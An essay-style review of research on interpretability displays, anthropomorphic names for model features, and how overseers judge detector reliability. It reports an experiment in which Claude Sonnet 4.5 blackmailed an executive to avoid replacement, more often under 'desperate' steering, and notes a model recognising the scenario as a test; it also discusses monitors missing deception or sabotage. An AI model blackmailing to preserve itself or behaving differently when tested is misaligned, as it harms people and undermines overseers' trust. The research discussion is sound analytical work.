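If the display justified people's trust, and its readings were correct, trust should rise for someone whose chart indicated an honest chatbot and fall for someone whose chart indicated a sycophantic one. One participant described something like this. They had asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them, and the chatbot then gave false information. But a single case can't show that such readings were usually correct. Comparing the groups also can't show whether people with the chart trusted their chatbots too much or people without it trusted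 theirs too little, because the two groups' finished chatbots had similar scores and so, by that measure, deserved the same trust.

The evidence that the display raised trust is weak. Participants also rated their trust before they saw the display, and the group that was about to see it already gave somewhat higher ratings. That early difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.19), but neither was the difference between the groups in how much trust changed (p = 0.44). If ratings varied about as much before the chat as after it, roughly 0.3 of the final 0.47-point gap existed before anyone saw the display. The experiment also does not show that the trust was earned.

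Researchers could distinguish between the two interpretations by showing some users a chart from another person's chatbot. If trust rose just as much, the accuracy of the measurements could not be the reason.

### A display that follows the conversation

Karny and colleagues (2026) tested whether a display changed what people thought a chatbot was like. In their experiment, 246 US adults each talked to two chatbots for ten minutes apiece, a helpful assistant and a bold character willing to role-play. Participants read each chatbot's instructions, rated it on six traits, talked to it, and rated it again.

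Nobody saw a display during the first conversation. In the second, 81 people again saw only definitions of the traits, 85 saw a static chart calculated from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message. The third group also saw a panel that traced one trait through the conversation, and the interface highlighted whichever trait had just changed most.

The researchers calculated each participant's error by comparing the ratings with the activation scores. They squared the six differences, averaged them and took the square root, which gives larger differences more weight. For example, someone who is off by 0.3 on five traits and by 0.9 on the sixth has an error of 0.46, although the average difference is 0.4. They mainly compared ratings made after the conversation with each trait's average activation score over all turns.

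On average, the two displays reduced this error by 0.36 standard deviations compared with no display. If errors in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 percent of the time. The changing display reduced errors by 0.32 standard deviations more than the static one, which implies reductions of about 0.5 for the changing display and 0.2 for the static one, compared with no display. With groups of this size, a reduction of 0.2 can't be reliably distinguished from no effect. The benefit was concentrated among people who talked to the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

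Displays also improved the ratings people made before the conversation, by 0.49 standard deviations. But the chart was next to the form when participants made those ratings, and the researchers treat the improvement mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

Over the course of the study, participants who never saw a display became 0.41 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, and their trust in it rose by 0.27 points. Neither rating rose among people who had seen a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays tempered overconfidence. This is plausible, since those without one became more confident without becoming more accurate by the study's measure. However, they infer this from a rise in one group and no rise in the others, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the changes differed. The trust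 result also conflicts with the 2025 experiment, where the people with the display ended up trusting more.

### Why the two experiments had different results

The later experiment found that displays improved people's judgments, while the earlier one found hardly any effect except on trust. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 246 |
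| Who wrote the chatbot's instructions | Participants | Researchers |
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Traits | 8 | 6 |
| Variation in scores explained by intended trait level | 34–90% | at least 90% |
| When the display changed | When participants revised the instructions | Never, or after every message |
| What participants rated after using the display | Confidence and trust | Each trait, confidence and trust |

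The difference in what participants rated probably matters most. In the 2025 experiment, they predicted the chatbot's traits before they saw the chart and did not rate them again. The experiment therefore tested whether the display made people feel more able to predict behaviour, but not whether it made them more accurate. The two experiments roughly agree on confidence, which did not rise among display users in 2026 either.

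Whether the chart updates during the conversation probably matters too. Most people in the 2025 study wrote only one or two sets of instructions, so their chart stayed the same as they chatted. The static chart in the 2026 study was similar and seems to have helped only slightly. People who saw the changing chart got feedback after each message and could connect what they had just typed with the trait that changed. One of them asked about national politics and then about retirement savings, and noted "which questions made them swing the most".

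The participants in 2026 had other advantages. They had practised the ratings in the first conversation and had fewer traits to follow, and the researchers told them to pay attention to how the chatbot's personality changed. The scores were also better. The earlier experiment had only about 40 people in each group, so it would more likely than not have missed an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the size the later experiment found for the two displays together. Since all of these things changed at once, the two experiments can't show how much each contributed.

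### Scoring users against the display itself

In the 2026 experiment, a user counts as accurate if their ratings agree with the same activation scores that the display shows. Users who see the display could therefore be marked as more accurate than users who don't, even if the scores are wrong and seeing them makes users' judgments worse.

Karny and colleagues answer that participants could not simply copy the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. This is a fair reply to the charge that the task was trivial, since people with the changing chart had to remember and combine many readings, and people with the static chart never saw the readings they were marked against. But combining readings doesn't make them correct, so the reply shows only that users absorbed what the display showed them, not that it described the chatbot's behaviour accurately.

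Some of the improvement may also come from learning the scale. A person without a display cannot know whether an ordinary friendly chatbot scores 0.2 or 0.8 on empathy. If she rates it 0.8 and the score is 0.2, her answer counts as a large error, although she may have described the chatbot as well as someone who had seen the display.

In the first conversation, when nobody had a display, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes with the chatbot than before. For the role-playing chatbot, the error rose from 0.63 to 0.71 when measured against the scores from its instructions, and was still 0.69 when measured against the average over the conversation. The researchers take this as evidence that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But the scores may measure something other than what the chatbot writes, which would also explain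 the result.

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot how to make friends and how to get into audiobook narration, and found it "very kind and empathetic". The participant had seen the changing chart but preferred to judge from the text, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. Its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so Karny and colleagues count the rating as the largest possible error on that trait, though they also say that the replies read as supportive on the surface.

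The researchers argue for using activations because a model can have a disposition that its text doesn't reveal. This makes sense for sycophancy, since a model might drop an accurate answer to please the user, who would see only a confident reply. The argument is less convincing for empathy, because the researchers built the empathy vector from responses whose text another model had judged empathetic. When a kind reply gets a negative score, the text seems the better guide to whether the reply is kind. The scale's zero could also be in the wrong place, in which case −0.38 might be an ordinary level of warmth.

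Another case suggests that the scores follow the text at least some of the time. A participant with the static chart saw a reading of slightly empathetic (+0.08) but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The empathy score had dropped to −0.65 after they asked about retirement accounts, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. The participant rated empathy at −0.7 without seeing any of those later scores. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often text and score agree.

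Comparing users' judgments with an independent standard would settle much of this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compared lay users' trust in a model with its performance on the 15 skin-lesion predictions they judged. Participants could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of predictions, but not for trusting the model more or less. To assess a chatbot's empathy independently, researchers could ask people who had not seen the scores to rate the transcripts. For sycophancy, they could have users state a mistaken opinion and record whether the chatbot agreed. A display would be useful if it led users to reject that agreement while still accepting the chatbot's correct answers.

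### Letting users alter the computation

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows words instead of traits. A language model normally turns only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The display applies the same final step to earlier layers, so users can see which next words each layer's activations make most likely. It also lets users copy an activation from one sentence into another. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". If a user drags in an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the prediction can change to "Paris", which shows that the activation carried enough information to change the answer.

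Sixty-one people without a background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. Out of 13 questions about language models, the PatchLens group answered 7.44 correctly on average and the Transformer Explainer group answered 8.66. These results are consistent with anything from no difference to a sizeable advantage for the guide. One question used a term that only the guide taught.

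PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. When the researchers put ratings and test scores on a common scale, PatchLens users' ratings were higher than their scores on six of nine topics, while the other group's were higher on only one. This is weak evidence of the illusion of explanatory depth, because the common scale arbitrarily treats a rating of 3 as equivalent to 50 percent correct, and the average excess was only about 5 percentage points.

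Looking inside a model can also make people less confident that they understand it. Lincroft and colleagues first ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy students examined a model's layers using a more technical tool. Some became more confident that they could explain how a model produces text. Others, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident. One student wrote that they now understood "a lot less about how LLMs work".

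The experiment did not measure trust or reliance, and it is hard to predict what people will do after learning how a model works. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations made people ignore more of its right recommendations (*a* fell) but did not make them adopt fewer of its wrong ones (*b* did not fall). They also cite a two-hour workshop that made students better at judging a model's responses. Both were lessons rather than activation displays.

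### Whether a display changes how much mind people see

None of these experiments with activation displays asked people how far the model could plan, decide or feel. Few such displays exist for ordinary users. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) classified 11 interfaces that expose the insides of neural networks, and only TalkTuner and the two displays by Karny and colleagues were for people without technical training. Huang, Yeh and colleagues suggest that designers describe a model's internals in the language of algorithms and computation, but say researchers still need to test whether this reduces anthropomorphism.

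Participants' comments give only hints of what they concluded. Six TalkTuner users said that the model's picture of them partly resembled how people treat each other, and one found it "very reassuring" that chatbots form assumptions as humans do. Five found it uncomfortable to see what the model had inferred, including one who disliked the thought of an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen". Learning something true about the mechanism seems to have made the chatbot more like a person to some of these users. In Karny and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a participant who had used the trait chart wrote about learning to "tweak her personality".

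One user of PatchLens, which lets people take a prediction apart layer by layer, still praised its breakdown of "how the AI thinks about each following word". The user may have meant "thinks" only as a figure of speech. To test this, researchers could ask people who had used a chatbot with a display to rate it on the 40 capacities from the video experiment, and compare their ratings with those of people who had used the same chatbot without one.

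## How psychological names for internal features affect perceived agency

Contrary to what Weizenbaum expected, learning how a language model works could also make it seem more mind-like, because researchers who look inside these models often describe their findings in psychological terms, such as that a model plans or has a kind of emotion. Gray and colleagues counted planning among the capacities that make up agency, so someone who reads that researchers have found planning inside a model has a new reason to think of it as an agent. Psychological terms may also suggest things that nobody measured, as three findings from 2025 and 2026 illustrate.

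### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, rather than only when it reached the last word.

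They then altered these features. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the likely ending and the words leading up to it. When they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, the next line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time. One couplet about boxes of books ended "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". They also tested other positions in the carrot couplet, but intervening had an effect only at the line break.

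Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, and in a limited sense it is, because the model represents an ending in advance and that representation shapes the words leading up to it. In the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a commenter who is apparently one of the researchers describes an even smaller case as "very, very small scale planning". To write "An astronomer" correctly, a model has to anticipate "astronomer" when it chooses "An".

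TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* gave general readers a grander version, reporting that Claude had begun "thinking" about rhymes, contrary to the view that models are sophisticated autocomplete. Journalists didn't introduce this language. Anthropic's own public summary of the research describes a shared space of concepts "where thinking can happen". The experiment covers only single lines of verse, and the user had asked for the rhyme, so it doesn't show that Claude forms goals and works toward them over days, as a reader might conclude. Other evidence might support that conclusion. The researchers found the rhyme features in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

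### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers used these stories to build a vector for each emotion. The method was much like the one used for the trait vectors in the previous section, except that they compared each emotion with the average of all 171. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

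They tested the vectors by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations or subtracting it from them as the model runs. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails showing that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

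Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. They add that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A reader may still conclude that Claude was desperate. At least one scientific commentary, from Stanford's Luo Lab, went some way in that direction by suggesting that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models.

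The model uses the same vectors for its own character, for the user and for people in stories, so a high reading on the "desperate" vector doesn't show who is desperate. The vector also responded when a user wrote about being unemployed for 18 months and getting an eviction notice. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so they don't measure a lasting mood. The steering result is stronger evidence about the assistant itself, because steering changed what the assistant did.

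Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors represent emotion concepts but don't amount to functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They would accept that a model has emotions if its emotion representations reorganised its processing in a similarly sustained way. They say this doesn't happen in Claude, where each pass through the network has a fixed structure.

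This part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because a network with a fixed structure can still shift its attention. How much a language model draws on each earlier word depends on its activations. Researchers could check whether adding the "desperate" vector concentrates attention on the threat, and whether the effect continues after they stop adding the vector.

### A "consciousness vector"

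Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and academia, used a more loaded name in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. In each of three small models, one from Meta and two from Google, they found a direction in the activations along which the model agreed more strongly that it was conscious, and steered the model in that direction. Steering raised the models' average rating of their own minds from 2.17 to 7.04 on a scale from 0 to 10. It raised their ratings of animals from 4.04 to 7.54 and of technology from 1.88 to 6.82, while their ratings of humans stayed at about 7. The steered models also endorsed more supernatural beliefs.

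The researchers call the direction a "consciousness vector", but say they are not concerned with whether models are conscious. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* described the steering as moving a model towards "greater feelings of consciousness". Readers could take this to mean that the steering had made the model more conscious, although the researchers measured only its answers to questionnaires.

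The name may be wrong even as a description of those answers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an attempt to build the same kind of vector in two other models, using the public example answers from which Kim and colleagues had derived theirs. Steering made these models say more readily that they had feelings, but also that they held a passport or a driver's licence. In one model, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points for mental attributes and 3.4 for plainly false non-mental ones, on a scale from 0 to 9. Nearly all the example answers were about mental attributes, so the vector may have captured a general tendency to claim attributes, mental or not.

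The original results are also consistent with a vector that pushes every answer toward the same part of the scale. After steering, the average ratings for the models themselves, chatbots, technology, nature, animals and humans all lay between 6.8 and 7.6. The rating for humans stayed flat, as it would under this explanation, because it was already in that range. Kim and colleagues did check physical attributes such as durability, but they tested how training had changed the directions inside a model, not whether steering changed the model's answers about those attributes. Their vectors may be more specific than the ones in the later paper, and asking their three models about passports would be a simple way to find out.

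### When a mental name is justified

People usually defend mental terms by saying that they help predict what a system will do. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, appeals to Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who works out an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't attribute a goal to it. The same argument applies to features. Knowing that a vector stands for desperation, and not just that it is called "vector 83", lets a person guess that adding it will make a cornered assistant more likely to blackmail someone.

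This is a good defence, but it justifies a name only as far as predictions based on it come true. A feature also should not affect anything its name does not cover, and the vector that affected answers about passports failed that test. Some predictions based on the emotion names would fail too. Adding the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, as did adding the "happy" one, although a reader might expect sadness to work like a milder form of desperation.

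Some mental terms have conditions that researchers can check. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. Researchers can rarely establish from behaviour alone that a model has such a representation, but they might be able to from its activations. The term "deception" would be much easier to defend if a model's activations represented the correct answer while it wrote a false one, and if altering that representation changed what it wrote. The rhyming experiment provided comparable evidence of planning. Researchers have no agreed test of this kind for consciousness.

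Critics reply that researchers often choose the name before they have evidence for it. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on humanlike AI failures, says that researchers often choose anthropomorphic terms when they first define what they will study, and that these terms sometimes imply intent. The name can also affect what researchers do next. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) gives the example of sycophancy, which researchers might try to fix with instructions about independence or self-assertion, as if the model were a timid employee.

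Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his caution on how people ordinarily use words such as "believes". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2023), he argues that a bare next-word predictor holds knowledge in roughly the way an encyclopedia does. It can't check its words against the world, so it makes little sense to say that it has beliefs. In his view, the word suits a chatbot better, and a system that can consult websites or control a robot better still. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he objects to readers who took him for a reductionist.

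By Shanahan's standard, mental terms suit today's systems better than the ones he first wrote about, since many now run code and operate other software. But his standard applies to whole systems, and a feature inside a system doesn't consult websites or talk to anyone. It might therefore be reasonable to say that Claude plans while treating "planning feature" as shorthand for a feature that affects later words.

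He also suggests describing a chatbot as playing a role, which lets writers use ordinary psychological words without claiming that the underlying model has a mind. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly attribute functional emotions to the model as it plays the character of an AI assistant. Readers may not distinguish the character from the model, especially when both are called Claude.

More neutral names would not necessarily stop readers from imagining motives. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation's success depends on what a person understands from it as well as on what it contains. They propose that people make sense of AI with the everyday concepts they use for human behaviour, and that misunderstanding is more likely when an explanation leaves out information these concepts call for. Someone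 who reads that "vector 83 raised the rate of blackmail" may still imagine a motive, because blackmailers normally have one. On this account, it may help more to add the missing information, such as the fact that the same vector responds to a user's desperation. Jacovi and colleagues based their argument on an analysis of explanation methods, so it remains a prediction about readers.

### Experiments on wording

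Most experiments have found that wording has a smaller effect on what people believe than warnings about it suggest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, warns that even the verb "say" can lead readers to see an intentional speaker. Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that wording affects beliefs.

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) measured perceived mind most directly. Its 529 participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, and below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots. Whether a news story used anthropomorphic or computational metaphors made no difference to the mental capacities they attributed to language models. The abstract doesn't give group sizes or a margin of error. If half the participants read each version,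 the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

To measure trust, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two language tutors, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each product. The 954 participants chose between the two products in each pair, one described anthropomorphically and the other plainly. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, they chose the one with the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times. The anthropomorphic share, 51 percent, is not reliably different from an even split.

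The results varied between products. In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, people chose descriptions with words such as "know" and "decide" 56.5 percent of the time, but these words appeared only in descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants. When the second study used them for tutors and shopping apps instead, the figure was 49.8 percent. For drones in the first study, the anthropomorphic descriptions presented the machine as acting on its own, and people preferred the plain versions, perhaps because they didn't want a drone to make choices. The researchers did not ask how much mind or agency people saw in the products, so the wording might have changed those judgments without changing trust.

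*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of realistic articles. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version included the statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and found evidence that wording made little difference to 12 of 13 outcomes when both technologies were combined. A separate group who read articles about the dangers of AI came away with a worse opinion of its impact on society, so a single reading session can change people's views.

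These results are weaker evidence about agency in language models than the combined figure suggests. Hou and colleagues did not ask about mental capacities. The closest outcomes they measured were how responsible an AI system is for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. The evidence on both outcomes was inconclusive for the articles about language models. The clear evidence of no effect came from the articles about recommendation systems and from combining the results for both types of system.

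In some settings, a single word can affect how people see an AI. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The word "trustworthy" did not measurably change their judgments of specific scenarios, but it made them see the AI as more benevolent.

People also respond to explicit claims that a machine has some capacity. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites evidence that describing AI as autonomous or sentient can prompt people to see a mind in it. The companion video had a similar effect, and people sent more money to a robot when they read that it could plan and control itself. By contrast, Hou and colleagues changed the wording of their articles while trying to keep the content the same.

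A report that researchers have found planning inside Claude uses a mental verb and tells readers that the model has a capacity they may not have known about. It also has the authority of a measurement. The weak effects of wording in general articles are therefore a poor guide to how such a report would affect readers.

### An experiment that could settle it

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same internal finding under both a psychological name and a neutral one. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with the three findings above.

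| Finding | Mental wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming | The model plans its rhyme before it writes the line. | Features for the line's last word are active before the line begins. |
| Emotion | Making the model more desperate made blackmail more common. | Adding a pattern from stories about desperate characters made blackmail more common. |
| Consciousness | Making the model feel more conscious made it see more mind in animals. | Adding a pattern from answers that claim consciousness raised its ratings of animals' minds. |

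The researchers would need at least four groups. One would read about the model without any internal finding, another would read the finding in neutral wording, and a third would read it in mental wording. The fourth would read the mental wording plus a sentence about its limits, for example that the "desperate" vector also responds to a user's desperation. All the texts should be equally long and technical, since jargon alone can make an explanation more satisfying. Comparing the neutral wording with no finding would test Weizenbaum's hypothesis. Comparing the mental wording with the neutral wording would isolate the effect of the name.

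Participants should rate planning, intentions and feelings separately, because a reader could reasonably credit Claude with planning a rhyme without crediting it with any feelings. They should also predict the results of experiments that researchers have already run, such as whether the "desperate" vector responds to a message about an eviction or whether adding the "sad" vector makes blackmail more common. If mental names help people understand a model, the group that read them should predict more of these results correctly. If the names lead people to infer more than the measurements support, that group should make more of certain mistakes, such as assuming that a high reading always describes the assistant's own state.

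The experiment would need nearly 1,600 people, about 390 in each of its four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

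## Whether interpretability tools help overseers judge reliability

Developers, auditors and evaluators have to decide whether a model is safe without seeing everything it might do. Their tools show much more than the displays built for ordinary users, including thousands of named features and written descriptions of single activations. When a feature called "deception" becomes active, an overseer has to decide how much more suspicious to be. To do that, she needs to know how often the feature is active when the model is deceiving someone and how often it is active when the model is not, which she can't learn from the name.

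### How far a reading should move a careful judge

Suppose a model does something wrong in 1 percent of cases, and a detector flags 90 percent of those cases and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 cases, the detector flags 90 of the 100 problems and 495 of the 9,900 other cases. Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, so a flag raises the probability of a problem from 1 percent to about 15 percent. If a case isn't flagged, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged cases are problems.

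The same calculation works for any detector if the overseer uses odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of problem cases flagged / share of sound cases flagged)

When the detector flags a case, the ratio is 90/5, or 18, which raises the odds of a problem from 1:99 to 18:99. For a clean reading, the ratio is 10/95, because the detector misses 10 percent of problem cases and passes 95 percent of sound ones. An overseer who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about 85 percent of the time. Dismissing flags because most are false is also a mistake, since flagged cases are about 15 times as likely as average to be problems.

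Overseers rarely know these rates exactly. The table shows how the conclusions change if the detector is better or worse than they think.

| Problem cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Probability of a problem after a flag | Probability after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% | 0.13% |
| 30% | 5% | 6% | 0.74% |

Extra false alarms make a detector's flags much less informative but hardly affect what a clean result tells an overseer. Missed problems make both less informative. They are the more dangerous error for someone about to approve a model, because a clean result from a detector that catches only 30 percent of problems gives almost no reassurance.

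Measuring the detection rate takes many known problem cases. If a detector catches nine out of ten, the estimate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56 percent. At that rate, a clean reading would leave an almost 0.5 percent probability of a problem, more than four times what the overseer believed. Known cases also tend to come from models that researchers deliberately made misbehave, and a detector may do worse on problems that arise on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Overseers often don't know which row of the table applies to their detector.

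### Experiments with data scientists and lay judges

Overseers also have to read their tools correctly. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools and surveyed 197. One tool calculates Shapley values, the method behind the loan explanations described earlier. The other builds models that add up a separate contribution from each input, which users can inspect. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Technical training evidently doesn't protect people from the false sense of understanding found in lay users. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cited several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users made similar mistakes.

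People can also understand a model correctly and still miss its errors. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's whole formula, while others saw only its predictions. One version of the model used two facts about each apartment and the other used eight, but both made the same prediction for nearly every apartment. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw no formula and believed the model used eight facts.

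The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula had all the information needed to notice this, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with lower prices. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no reliable difference to how closely people followed the model, but those who saw it estimated the true price less accurately.

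Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who saw a formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This experiment also had fewer practice rounds and mixed the odd apartments in with the others, so the early estimates may not fully explain the improvement. The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence, because the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. An overseer who studies thousands of features could likewise overlook something odd in the transcript, and might do better to read the transcript first.

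### Looking for a flaw nobody has named

An overseer often doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created image classifiers with known flaws to test whether explanations reveal them. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. A model trained on those images learned to use the tag, which has nothing to do with a child's bones. They counted a model as flawed if adding such a cue to other images switched more than 85 percent of its answers to the category paired with that cue.

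They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible misleading cues. Some saw one of three explanations: a heatmap of the pixels that mattered, scores for how much named concepts affected the answer, or the training images that most influenced it. The table gives median ratings.

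| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, sound model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the flawed models. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the sound model, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily release a model that its reviewers rate that way. The flawed model's median rating was below 3 only among people who had both the warning and the concept scores.

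The heatmaps also produced false alarms. For dog breeds, the researchers measured how closely each heatmap matched one that marked only the planted tag. With the simplest heatmap method, the average match was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. An overseer who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model uses it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting misleading cues that nobody specified in advance, and it proposes a way to compare methods by how well they do this. The two positions are compatible, since an explanation can contain a clue that people fail to notice.

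A different limitation of concept scores is that someone must choose the concepts to test. If nobody thinks to test for hospital tags, they won't get a score. Sparse autoencoders could help because they find features without a predefined list of concepts.

### Features with plausible names

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few active features at a time. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one with 6,144 possible features to rebuild activations of 768 numbers, with only eight features active for each piece of a word. A common way to train such a network is to minimise

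‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁

where *x* is the original activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt one and *h* is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Neither term rewards features for matching ideas that people have. Researchers name them afterwards, usually by reading the passages in which each feature was active.

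Those passages can show that a feature is active for requests to do harm, but not how many such requests it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having a language model write ten new passages similar to the ones that activated each feature. In an autoencoder with about a million features, they found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures were not simply due to bad copies, since human judges rated 79 percent of a sample of passages that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated them.

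Only about 6 percent of these well-named features were active for half or fewer of the new passages, but Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They excluded features that were active too rarely to yield 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the passage was shortened. A feature for something like planning sabotage would probably be rare and depend on a long context, so the features that overseers care about most may be among the hardest to check. If a feature in the earlier example responded to only a fifth of the problem cases, a clean reading would lower the probability of a problem from 1 percent to 0.84 percent.

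In autoencoders with more features, the features also tended to respond less reliably to passages that matched their names. Adding features can give an overseer a more detailed list of names but make each name a less reliable guide to what its feature will respond to.

A feature's clear name is also weak evidence that changing the feature will change a model's behaviour as the name suggests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ranked 90 autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and by how well they could steer a model. The two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance (a correlation of about 0.30 by Kendall's tau). When the researchers selected the features with the largest effects on the next word, the correlation disappeared. A feature that steers poorly can still be a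 good detector, so this doesn't rule out using features to monitor a model. It is a reason to test what a feature does before concluding that it causes a behaviour.

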